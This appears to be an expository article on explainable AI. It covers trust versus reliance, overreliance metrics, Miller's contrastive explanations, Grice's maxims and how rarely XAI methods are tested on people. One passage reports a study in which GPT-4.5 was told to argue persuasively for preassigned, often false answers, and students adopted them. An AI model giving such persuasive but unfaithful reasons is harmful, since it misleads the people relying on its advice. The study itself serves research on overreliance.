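# Why people trust AI outputs they do not understand

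## What trust, reliance and explanation mean when an AI advises

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems advise people on matters such as medical symptoms, loan applications and legal questions, and most people who act on that advice could not say how the system arrived at it. Explainable AI (XAI) covers research and methods for making such outputs understandable to the people who receive them. XAI researchers took much of their vocabulary from earlier research on how pilots, ships' crews and factory operators use automatic equipment.

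People often rely on processes they cannot describe. Few patients know how a laboratory counts blood cells, and they would gain little by doubting every count. Machine advice is difficult to judge because it is often right but sometimes wrong, and people cannot tell which from the machine's workings. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on automatic equipment, gives examples of both too much trust and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their benefits. These examples show that neither more trust nor less is good in itself.

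### Why the workings stay hidden

An AI system is opaque when people cannot tell why a given input led to a given output. Commercial secrecy is sometimes the cause, but publishing the code would not make the system understandable. In a conventional program, a programmer writes the rules, so a reader who wants to know why it refused a loan can find the line that sets the minimum income. The code of a modern neural network instead describes a long series of simple calculations on large tables of numbers, called weights, and has no such line. The weights are set by training, which adjusts them repeatedly to reduce errors on examples. Large language models, which produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, have billions of weights.

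Someone with a model's code and weights can trace every multiplication and still not find an entry for "income too low", because the effect of each weight depends on many others. Specialists have linked some behaviours to particular groups of weights, but nobody can yet read a large model the way they would read a program. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe the internal processes of many current systems as largely inscrutable, and attribute the interest in explainable AI to worries about the safety and ethics of using these systems.

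One response is to build systems whose decisions people can follow, which Miller (2018) calls interpretability in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Another is to leave the system as it is and explain its decisions, which he calls explanation. He calls the person who receives an explanation the explainee. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, that person is the explainee and might receive four kinds of explanation.

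A feature-importance explanation lists the parts of the input that weighed most heavily, such as a loan applicant's short employment history. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) counts LIME among the first popular methods of this sort. LIME makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula approximates the model near that one case and may be quite wrong elsewhere. An example-based explanation shows past applicants whom the model treated as similar, but the person receiving it has to work out how they are similar. A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the result, for example that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been 3,000 higher. This gives the applicant something to act on but reveals little about how the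 model weighs everything else.

Reasons written by a language model are the easiest to read, and the reader can ask follow-up questions, but they may also have the weakest connection to whatever produced the answer. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), researchers assigned an answer to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since retired, and told it to argue for that answer as persuasively as it could. Students then discussed science and logic questions with it. On the last question of the session, they adopted the model's answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% of the time when it was true, a difference well within chance. The model's reasons cannot have produced its answers, because the researchers had chosen the answers beforehand.

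A model without such instructions may give reasons that reflect its actual processing more closely, but a reader cannot tell from the text whether they do. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what produced the output. Miller loosely defines explainable AI as an agent "revealing underlying causes" of a decision. By that standard, reasons written to follow such instructions are not explanations, even if they sound good.

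### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In their model, which draws on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, beliefs about the equipment shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances permit. Reliance is an act, such as leaving the autopilot on or entering the AI's answer as one's own. Other writers define trust as a willingness to depend on a system under uncertainty, which is closer to action but still a state of mind that a person can have without doing anything. Trust may rest on judged competence or on feelings such as warmth. Psychologists call trust based on feelings affective trust.

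A system's trustworthiness consists of the properties that justify trusting it. People can misjudge these, so Everett and colleagues distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness. They argue that engineers can make a system reliable but cannot program trust, because trust comes from the impressions people form. Lee and See sort the grounds for those impressions into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Users can know little about the process of an opaque system, and explainable AI (XAI) is an attempt to restore some of that knowledge.

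Some philosophers argue that people can rely on an AI, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it, because genuine trust requires a partner who can bear good will or respond to obligations. Everett and colleagues accept that this may be correct but argue that people treat AI as something to trust anyway. In a preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

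Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the equipment can do. Overtrust exceeds the equipment's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Trust can still match by luck. For example, someone who trusts a good medical app because of its tasteful design would also trust a bad app with the same design. Warranted trust is a stricter notion, because the system's actual trustworthiness must cause the trust, and the trust must rise and fall with it.

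### What people say and what they do

Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires. The most widely used, the Trust in Automation Scale, has 12 items such as "I am confident in the system", each rated on a seven-point scale. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested it on 270 people in the United States, who each read a short description of a self-driving car, a phone-plan assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. Trust scores were higher for the systems that performed well. A statistical model that included the scores accounted for more than 70% of the variation in how far people said they would follow the system. However, participants did not use a real system, and answered both sets of questions about an imagined situation.

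The connection looks weaker where researchers recorded behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between people's trust answers and their tendency to follow an AI's recommendations, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation. The earlier, larger figure comes from a different task and includes the contribution of other predictors, so the gap between the two percentages doesn't show how much weaker the connection is. The difference is in the direction Lee and See's chain would suggest, since attitudes are closer to intentions than to actions.

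Whether people rely on a system depends on more than whether they trust it. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a device but have no time to switch it on, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters. Visser and colleagues cite work by Lee and Moray in which operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. For the same reason, a person who has no idea of the answer may follow advice from an AI they think poorly of.

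Jones and colleagues found something similar. In their first experiment, 37 students talked with an advisor that argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. The fifth question was one the student had felt very unsure about, and 61% adopted the advisor's answer. The researchers would expect roughly 40% to do so from chance switching. When asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow this advisor in a real situation, the students gave an average answer of 2.5 out of 7. The discrepancy between what they did and what they said is large, though the group was small and no money depended on their answers. The rating also came after the last conversation, so it may not reflect what the students thought when they followed the advice.

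Interviews also suggest that trust and reliance can differ. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they distrusted AI because of its shallow reasoning, weak mathematics and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but they still relied on it heavily, apparently because social barriers kept them from consulting human experts. According to Everett and colleagues, the opposite pattern is better documented: people say they trust a system but then do not use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. A finding that an explanation raised trust scores therefore does not show whether people acted differently or whether they should have.

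### The four outcomes of advice

Whether a person should have accepted advice depends on whether the advice was right. In a hypothetical set of 100 yes/no decisions, an AI is right on 80. The person sees each output and accepts or rejects it. Because there are only two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong output gives the right answer.

| | AI right (80) | AI wrong (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
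| Person accepts | 72 (correct decision) | 15 (wrong decision: overreliance) | 87 |
| Person rejects | 8 (wrong decision: underreliance) | 5 (correct decision) | 13 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts, here 15/20, or 75%. The underreliance rate is the share of right outputs that the person rejects, here 8/80, or 10%. Final accuracy is (72 + 5)/100, or 77%. The AI alone would have scored 80%, as would the person if they had accepted every output. They finished three points lower because they rejected 8 right outputs and caught only 5 wrong ones.

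Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. They argue that neither figure shows whether reliance is appropriate, meaning that people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. The invented case supports this, because the same 87 acceptances could consist of all 80 right outputs and 7 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 93%, or of 67 right outputs and all 20 wrong ones, for 67%. Different patterns of reliance can also produce the same accuracy. Someone who accepts 68 right outputs and 11 wrong ones also reaches 77% accuracy, but with an overreliance of 55% and an underreliance of 15%.

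The person in the table accepts 90% of the right outputs and 75% of the wrong ones. If they had picked which 87 outputs to accept at random, about 70 would have been right and 17 wrong. Their scrutiny of individual outputs led them to accept only two or three more right outputs, and as many fewer wrong ones, than chance would have.

Published rates need careful reading because researchers use different denominators. The formulas for overreliance and underreliance that Raees and Papangelis list divide by the number of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, and they count overreliance only when the person gave up a correct first answer for a wrong one. They therefore depend on what the person would have decided alone, which the table leaves out. Many of the 72 accepted outputs may have matched the person's own view, in which case the advice changed nothing. For this reason,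 participants in 20 of the 22 experiments answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer.

### The hope behind explainable AI

When Miller wrote in 2018, many AI applications had few users, which he attributed partly to ethical concerns and partly to a lack of trust. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) proposed to address the lack of trust. Their "running hypothesis", as Miller called it, was that more transparent or explainable systems would leave people "better equipped to understand and therefore trust the intelligent agents". This assumes that explanation leads to understanding and that understanding leads to trust, and either step can fail. Miller doubted his colleagues' approach to the first step because most relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. His survey sets out what philosophers and psychologists had already learned about explanation.

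Visser and colleagues and Everett and colleagues both report mixed results for the hypothesis as a whole. One likely reason is that an explanation can show that an output rests on good grounds, but it can also expose a fault the user would otherwise have missed, in which case trust should fall. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, gave an example of the second use, in which an explanation revealed a false causal link behind a prediction. Yet Visser and colleagues observe that Ribeiro and colleagues wrote of "getting humans to trust" machine learning when they described the general benefit of explanations.

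If the person in the table trusted the AI more in general, they would accept some of the 8 right outputs they had rejected, but also some of the 5 wrong outputs they had correctly rejected. An explanation improves their decisions only if it reduces one kind of error by more than it increases the other, and a trust questionnaire cannot measure that.

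## Explanations answer a question about one thing rather than another

Miller's survey, which first circulated in 2017, draws on more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science about how people explain things to one another. He highlights four findings that he believed most AI researchers did not know. Explanations are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened rather than another. People select one or two causes from many, and their selection is biased. They find explanations that cite causes more satisfying than those that cite probabilities. Explanation is social, because people tailor what they say to what the listener already believes.

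### The fact and the foil

A journalist supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered, "That's where the money is." His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, traces the case for contrastive explanation to the philosopher Garfinkel, who used this story to argue that people always explain an event relative to a set of alternatives.

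In the question "Why P rather than Q?", the philosopher Peter Lipton called P, the event that happened, the "fact" and Q, the alternative, the "foil". The foil is usually the outcome the person expected, and people often leave it unsaid. Miller gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed. It fails if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do that too.

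Under Lipton's Difference Condition, someone explaining why P happened rather than Q has to name one of P's causes and also point to the absence of any matching event on Q's side. An example from the philosopher David Lewis shows why the absence matters. In 1979 Lewis went to Melbourne rather than Oxford because Monash University in Melbourne had invited him. On Lewis's account of explanation, the invitation explains his choice because it would not have been among the causes of a visit to Oxford. But that would be true even if Oxford had also invited him, and then Monash's invitation would not explain his choice. Lipton's condition excludes this case because it also requires that Oxford did not invite him.

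Some experimental evidence suggests that people look for such differences without prompting. In a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, which Miller reviews, some participants described a set of robots and others explained why the robots belonged to a category. Those who described the robots mentioned more features overall, while those who explained concentrated on features that set one category apart from another.

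Miller goes further and says that people request only contrastive explanations, but the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber argue that a curious person may want to know how something came about without having an alternative in mind. They agree that contrastive questions typically follow a surprise. Questions about AI advice probably come from surprise more often than from curiosity, since people have less reason to ask about an answer they expected.

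### One output, several explanations

Miller illustrates the idea with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) by their body parts. He keeps the zoology simple:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
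| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose the program labels a picture "fly" and someone asks, "Why a fly rather than a beetle?" In the table, flies and beetles differ only in their eyes, so the answer is that the animal has five eyes, not two. Bees also have five eyes, so someone who expected a bee needs to hear instead that the animal has no stinger and has two wings, not four. The program did the same thing in both cases, but neither answer would help the other person.

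A feature-importance explanation would give both people the same list of weights. Having six legs might rank high, because it separates flies from spiders, but neither person was thinking of a spider. Each would have to work out which features mattered for their question.

Using a single weight for each feature can also mislead. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) gives the example of someone who believes an animal is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If they learn that it has three wings, they will assume it lost one and still call it a bee. If it has two, they may decide it is a fly. They will call it a spider only if it has no wings and eight legs. The importance of the wings therefore depends on how much their number changes and on the number of legs, which a single weight per feature cannot represent.

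A system needs to know the foil to answer the right question. It can ask, but that may be impractical. Lipton considered reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not P?" and showed that a full answer would then have to include every cause of P. Miller suggests using the normal case as the foil instead. For example, a system that diagnoses someone with glaucoma could show how their symptoms differ from those of typical people without the disease.

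### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation, such as the one about the loan applicant's extra 3,000 in income, gives a small change to the input that would alter the result. A contrastive explanation gives the difference between two specified outcomes. For the fly, the smallest change that produces another animal in the table is from five eyes to two, which makes it a beetle. This explanation is correct, but it does not help someone who expected a bee.

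Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that the distinction blurs when only two outcomes are possible. If a bank can only approve or refuse a loan, a refused applicant's foil must be approval, and any change that alters the decision leads to approval. The missing 3,000 then serves as both kinds of explanation.

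### A formal definition

Miller formally defined the Difference Condition using structural causal models, which he took from the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl. Such a model consists of variables and functions that determine the value of one variable from the values of others. In the arthropod program, the variables are the five features and the output, and the table is the function for the output. Any combination of features not in the table gives the output "unknown".

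In this model, a feature is a cause of the output if a different value would have changed the output. All five features of the fly are causes in this sense. A contrastive cause is a pair of values for the same variable (or set of variables), one actual and one hypothetical, that meets five conditions:

- The actual value is at least part of a cause of the fact.
- The foil did not happen.
- In some situation that the model allows, the hypothetical value would be at least part of a cause of the foil.
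- The actual and hypothetical values have nothing in common.
- No larger set of variables meets the other four conditions.

For "Why a fly rather than a bee?", two pairs qualify: no stinger instead of a stinger, and two wings instead of four. The six legs helped cause the output "fly", but they would also have helped cause "bee", so the fourth condition excludes them. Miller proves that changing all the contrastive causes to their hypothetical values produces the foil. Here, adding a stinger and two more wings changes the output from "fly" to "bee". If someone asks why the output was not "octopus", no pair qualifies, because the program has no such category. Miller thinks the explanation should then simply be that the foil is impossible.

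A second definition covers questions about two real cases, such as why the program labelled one picture "fly" but another "bee", or why an updated version gives a different output for the same picture. Miller also distinguishes causes from explanations, which must tell the person receiving them something new. For example, someone who already knows the animal has no stinger needs to hear only about the wings.

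The definition assumes that the explainer knows the causal model. That assumption holds for a table with five features but not for a large neural network. For such a network, the definition specifies what a contrastive explanation should contain but not how to obtain it.

Some philosophers doubt that explaining a contrast requires anything beyond an ordinary theory of explanation. Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about a more complicated fact. According to Miller, Ruben similarly defined a contrastive explanation as a conjunction of the histories of the two events.

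Lipton replied that the two questions need different answers. To explain "P and not Q", one must explain P in full and then explain why Q did not happen. Answering "Why P rather than Q?" can take much less. In Miller's example, someone who knows only how many wings an animal has cannot list everything that led the program to label it a bee, but can correctly say that it is a bee rather than a fly because it has four wings, not two. Lipton's reply shows that a contrastive answer takes less knowledge to give and leaves the listener less to sort through, but it does not rule out an ordinary theory with an added rule for leaving out shared causes.

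### How people choose among causes

Most events have far more causes than people want to hear. The psychologist Hilton drew the causal chain for a short story, only a few paragraphs long, about a fatal car accident and found more than 20 events and 30 causes. Miller reports that people shorten such chains mainly by comparing the fact with the foil, and also prefer causes that are unusual, intentional or recent. For example, people say that the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals. They do not mention atmospheric oxygen, which the explosion also required, because it is present at every launch. Leaving it out saves time and loses little, since the listener already knows about it.

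People also prefer causes that bear more responsibility for the outcome. Chockler and Halpern define an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. If a committee of five approves a plan unanimously, two other members would have to switch sides before any one member's vote decided the outcome, so each member's responsibility is 1/3. If the vote is three to two, each supporter's responsibility is 1. In an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, participants divided up responsibility for a team's win or loss in a counting game. A version of this formula predicted their judgments better than simpler models did.

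The same preferences can draw attention to the wrong cause. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that a Mr. Jones had died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. In one version, Mr. Jones had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view, and in another he had taken his normal route but left work early. Participants imagined that they were his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "If only". Those who read about the unusual route tended to change the route, and those who read about the early departure tended to change the time. Yet a driver on drugs is a much better reason to expect a collision than a scenic route. Participants changed the driver's actions more often when they took the perspective of the driver's family instead.

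Blame has a similar effect. McCloy and Byrne wrote a story in which a man's stops on the way home made him late, with terrible results. Participants more often named a stop as a cause when they thought it inappropriate, such as buying a burger, than when they approved of it, such as visiting his parents.

An AI explanation that followed these habits would seem natural but could misrepresent the system. Suppose a loan model rejects someone mainly because of a low income, which is common among applicants, and to a small extent because of one missed payment, which is rare. The applicant might readily accept an explanation that mentioned only the missed payment, because it is unusual and blameworthy, but that explanation would leave out the main reason for the rejection.

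Leaving causes out can make an explanation less useful, even when the remaining causes are accurate. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in accuracy and in how many of the causes they covered. People understood the recommender best when the explanations were both accurate and complete, although these took more effort. They liked accurate but incomplete explanations least, and asked for more clarification after reading them. A short explanation therefore helps when the causes it omits are irrelevant to the person's question, but it can also leave out something they need to know.

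### Causes and probabilities

Miller claims that people find an explanation unsatisfying when it cites a statistical pattern without a cause. He summarises this finding as "probabilities probably don't matter", but adds that truth and likelihood do matter. If a student asks why they scored 50% on an exam, telling them that most students scored about 50% does not help. Explaining why most students did badly helps more, and explaining what this student got wrong helps even more.

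The finding is harder to apply to a system that learned from statistics. In an imaginary dialogue Miller wrote for the arthropod program, a user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs. The answer is that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had the label "spider". This explains the program's behaviour, because training on those labels produced it, but not why spiders have eight legs. A story about how spiders evolved might satisfy the user more but be less faithful to what the program did.

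People's preference for simple explanations can also outweigh probability. Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. Participants preferred pregnancy, which explained all three symptoms, to a combination of three separate causes. This might have been sensible, since three separate problems at once may be less likely than one pregnancy. Lombrozo therefore ran a similar experiment and told some participants how common each illness was, using numbers that made the combination more likely than the single cause. The preference for the single cause weakened but did not disappear, and participants chose the combination only when it was much more likely.

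Miller writes that if a designer's goal is to generate trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better. Such an explanation might well increase trust, but that trust would not be warranted.

### Predicting what a person would have answered

A system can learn someone's foil by asking for their answer before it gives advice, but people tend to dislike receiving advice after they have decided. Buçinca and colleagues tried predicting the foil instead. Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommended pilates. In the contrastive explanation, many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility. The one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates,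 including its intensity and group setting.

To generate the contrasts, the researchers fitted one scoring formula to an exercise expert's choices and another to the choices of untrained online workers. The second formula supplied the foil, so it predicted what people choose on average rather than what a particular participant would choose. The program then scored both exercises on each feature using the expert's weights, subtracted one set of scores from the other, and kept the features that differed. GPT-4, a language model, put the result into prose. A system can therefore use feature weights to answer a contrastive question if it does the subtraction for the user.

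The researchers recruited 800 adults in the United States and analysed the results of 628, after excluding people who answered unusually fast or slowly or seemed to have misunderstood the task. Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 in one of five conditions, then five more alone. One group had no AI. Each of the other groups received either a one-sided explanation or a contrast with the predicted foil, a randomly chosen exercise, or the answer the participant had just given. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was right on 10 of the 14 questions.

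| Condition | Correct answers alone afterwards | Wrong AI suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with own answer | 43% | 59% |

The scores for answers alone are adjusted for participants' scores on the first five questions. People who saw the predicted foil scored eight percentage points higher than those who saw one-sided explanations, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02) but less than half a question out of five. The evidence that the choice of foil mattered is weaker, since the difference between predicted and random foils could more easily be chance (p = 0.09). The researchers suggest that a random exercise was often fairly sensible anyway. They tested people only immediately afterwards, so the experiment does not show whether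 the improvement lasted.

Across the groups with AI, how competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they improved. People who felt more connected to the AI, on a scale that included questions about trust, gave more correct answers while using it (r = 0.26) but also followed more of its wrong suggestions (r = 0.22).

The contrasts did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice. While they had AI help, participants who saw the predicted foil got 56% of the questions right and those who saw one-sided explanations got 58%, which was not a significant difference. Both groups did worse than the AI alone, which scored 71%. When the AI was wrong, participants with AI help chose the right exercise only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who answered the same questions without it.

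The design partly explains this. When the simulated AI was wrong, it suggested the exercise that untrained people were most likely to choose, so some participants might have chosen it anyway. The predicted foil was then the next most likely wrong answer. Participants therefore saw two wrong exercises compared using facts that were generally true, and could find the right one only by ignoring both. People who had answered first followed the AI's wrong suggestions just as often, perhaps because the explanation gave reasons against their specific answer. These contrasts always favoured the AI's choice, whereas evaluative AI gives evidence for and against each option. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing what happens when the AI is wrong and the foil is the better option.

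## Explanation as an exchange between people

A system that predicts which exercise someone had in mind, and contrasts its recommendation with that one, adapts its explanation to the listener. People routinely do this when they explain things to one another, which is the last of the four findings Miller highlights. He describes explanation as a transfer of knowledge within a conversation, in which the explainer decides what to say based on what they think the other person already believes. The conversation can be nonverbal. For example, someone could ask about an image by clicking part of it, and the system could answer by highlighting a region.

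Miller's main source is the psychologist Denis Hilton, who pointed out in 1990 that the verb "explain" has three places: someone explains something to someone. In Hilton's account, the explainer first diagnoses the cause of an event and then presents it to another person to close a gap in that person's knowledge. The presentation can fail even when the diagnosis is correct. A mechanic may correctly trace a breakdown to the alternator, but a driver who has never heard of an alternator still won't know why the car stopped. According to Miller, XAI researchers have concentrated on finding causes and neglected how to present them.

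In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, which Miller reviews, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a fight at school. The report described George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a partner, who was actually one of the researchers. Participants were led to believe that their partner knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither. They tended to cite a cause they believed their partner did not know. Explanations of the same event therefore varied with the listener, without anyone having to say anything false.

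*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) turns this idea into a method for systems that plan actions. It treats explanation as a way to reconcile the system's model of its task with a person's model of the system. Suppose a delivery robot takes a long route because a corridor is closed, but a member of staff believes the corridor is open. A program can search for the smallest correction to the staff member's model that would make the route seem sensible, and report only that the corridor is closed. The method needs some representation of both models, which is easier to obtain for a robot with a map and a list of goals than for a large neural network.

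### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation normally cooperate, each contributing what the exchange requires at that point. He sorted the rules they follow into four groups, called maxims. Hilton argued that good explanations follow these maxims too. The table applies them to a bank that has refused someone a loan.

| Maxim | What it requires | How the bank's explanation could break it |
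|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | A chatbot blames the applicant's job history without access to anything the loan model calculated |
| Quantity | Say as much as the listener needs, and no more | The letter lists all 60 features in the model, or says only "based on your data" |
| Relation | Be relevant | The applicant asks why the bank did not offer a smaller loan, and the reply describes how credit scores work |
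| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | The reply reads "DTI exceeds tier-2 threshold" |

Listeners expect speakers to follow these rules, so they look for a meaning when someone seems to break one. Someone who asks about a restaurant's food and hears "Well, it was certainly healthy" will gather that it did not taste very good. A machine's explanation may prompt similar inferences that nobody intended. An applicant whose letter mentions a missed payment will probably assume that the payment mattered, even if the software prints that line in every letter.

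Tetlock and Boettger found that irrelevant details can change people's judgments. They told participants that a student named David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts to the description raised the predicted grades when he studied 3 hours and lowered them when he studied 31. In a later study by Tetlock and colleagues, the effect disappeared among participants who were told that the facts were a random selection. Participants had apparently assumed that a speaker would mention only what mattered. Miller concludes that displaying a whole chain of causes may dilute the few that answer the user's question.

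The maxim of quality carries another risk, because a listener who assumes the speaker has evidence may not check for it. Citations in a chatbot's answer look like such evidence. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), an observational study of how people scrutinise chatbot answers, earlier experiments found that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when they only weakly support the answer.

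### Keeping track of what the listener knows

The right amount of information changes during a conversation, so Miller argues that an explaining system should at least keep track of what it has already explained. Some early systems did more. EDGE, which Cawsey developed in the early 1990s to teach complex principles through dialogue, kept a record of each user's knowledge and level of expertise. It updated the record by asking direct questions, such as whether the user knew a term, and by drawing inferences when the user asked for clarification. Cawsey tried it on only a few people and did not compare it with anything else. Miller suspects that later researchers lost interest in dialogue because they were busy simplifying neural networks, which were harder to understand than the rules in older systems.

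*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) illustrates what happens when a system ignores the conversation so far. In one scenario, a student named Kimi gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times, and an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation each time. Kimi's arithmetic is fine, but she misreads which term to isolate first. A human tutor would probably notice the pattern and ask what she was thinking. Mathur and Desai based the scenario on research about AI tutoring, not on an observed case, so it illustrates a possible failure but doesn't show how often it occurs.

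An explainer also needs to know when to stop. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed ending an explanation with an examination, in which the explainer asks new questions that the explainee can answer only by applying what they have learned. Answering them is better evidence of understanding than repeating the explanation, which shows only that the explainee remembers it, or saying "I see", which shows even less.

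### Beliefs and desires in machines

People usually explain one another's deliberate actions by citing beliefs and desires. They might say, for example, that a woman went back into the house because she wanted her key and thought it was inside. They use the same terms for things that have no mind. In 1944 Heider and Simmel showed participants a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, and participants described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. De Graaf and Malle argued in 2017 that people also assign human traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect these agents to explain themselves in the terms people use for human behaviour.

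Their later experiments suggest that the similarity has limits. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) describes how participants read about behaviours by either a human or a robot and rated how intentional, desirable and surprising each was. They rated some behaviours similarly for humans and robots, and others differently. People may also be less inclined to think that a loan model wants something than that a robot does, because a loan model does not move and act.

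Whether an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is faithful depends on the system. A planning program has explicit goals and a model of its surroundings, which Miller notes correspond fairly well to desires and beliefs. Saying that a robot turned left because it "wanted" to reach the ward can therefore accurately summarize its program. A model that scores loan applicants for risk may contain nothing similar, in which case "it thought you were unreliable" would be a figure of speech.

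The wording of an explanation also affects what listeners take to be true. Malle and colleagues distinguish "She went back because she thinks the key is in the house" from "She went back because the key is in the house". In the second version, the speaker seems to agree that the key is there. Similarly, "the system flagged the scan because there is a tumour" presents the system's output as fact, while "the system flagged the scan because it classified this area as a tumour" allows for error. The wording that allows for error is less natural but more suitable for advice that may be wrong.

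### Miller's argument for using the social sciences

Miller's case for changing XAI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The explanations are for people.
2. People produce and judge explanations in ways that philosophers and psychologists have studied.
3. XAI researchers have mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.
4. XAI should therefore build on the social sciences.

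Few would dispute that the explanations are for people, but an engineer looking for a fault needs a different explanation than a loan applicant does. Research on how people explain things mostly studies people talking to each other, so applying it to machines depends on the kind of similarity that de Graaf and Malle propose. The claim about researchers' intuitions is the easiest to check.

In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) examined whether research on explainable AI (XAI) drew on social science. Their subtitle includes the phrase "inmates running the asylum", which comes from Alan Cooper's book about programmers who design software for themselves and not for its users. They took 23 articles that researchers had suggested as reading for an XAI workshop, excluded a survey of psychological research, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be on topic. Eleven of the 17 cited no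 relevant social science, and only one described an algorithm derived from it. Four used data from behavioural studies in their evaluations, ten did not, and three were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate.

Miller and colleagues call this a light survey, and it covers too few papers to represent the field. It also shows that researchers who ignore psychology do not necessarily rely on intuition. The developers of LIME, for example, cited none of the relevant work but ran experiments to learn how people evaluated their explanations.

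### How often researchers test explanations on people

The most extensive recent count of explainable AI papers that test explanations on people is *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched a large database and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". The researchers read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested explanations on people. That is 54% of the 237 but only 0.7% of the 18,254.

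The true share is probably higher than 0.7%. The researchers searched for words such as "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "test", "trial" or "interview", but they did not include "study", so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not have qualified. They also did not read the other 18,001 papers, some of which may not have proposed a method of explanation. They point out that even if they had missed nine in ten of the tests, the share would be only 7%. In another review they cite, Nauta and colleagues found that only about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had evaluated explanations with users. That is probably a better estimate for papers that propose new methods.

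Suh and colleagues also state that none of the papers on the 2017 reading list included such tests, but the table in that earlier paper shows that some did. The general complaint persists in *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025), which cites several studies that trace most XAI work to researchers' intuitions about good explanations.

When researchers did run tests, the tests were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. In many tests, researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. Such tests can show at most that people like an explanation.

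### From a good explanation to warranted trust

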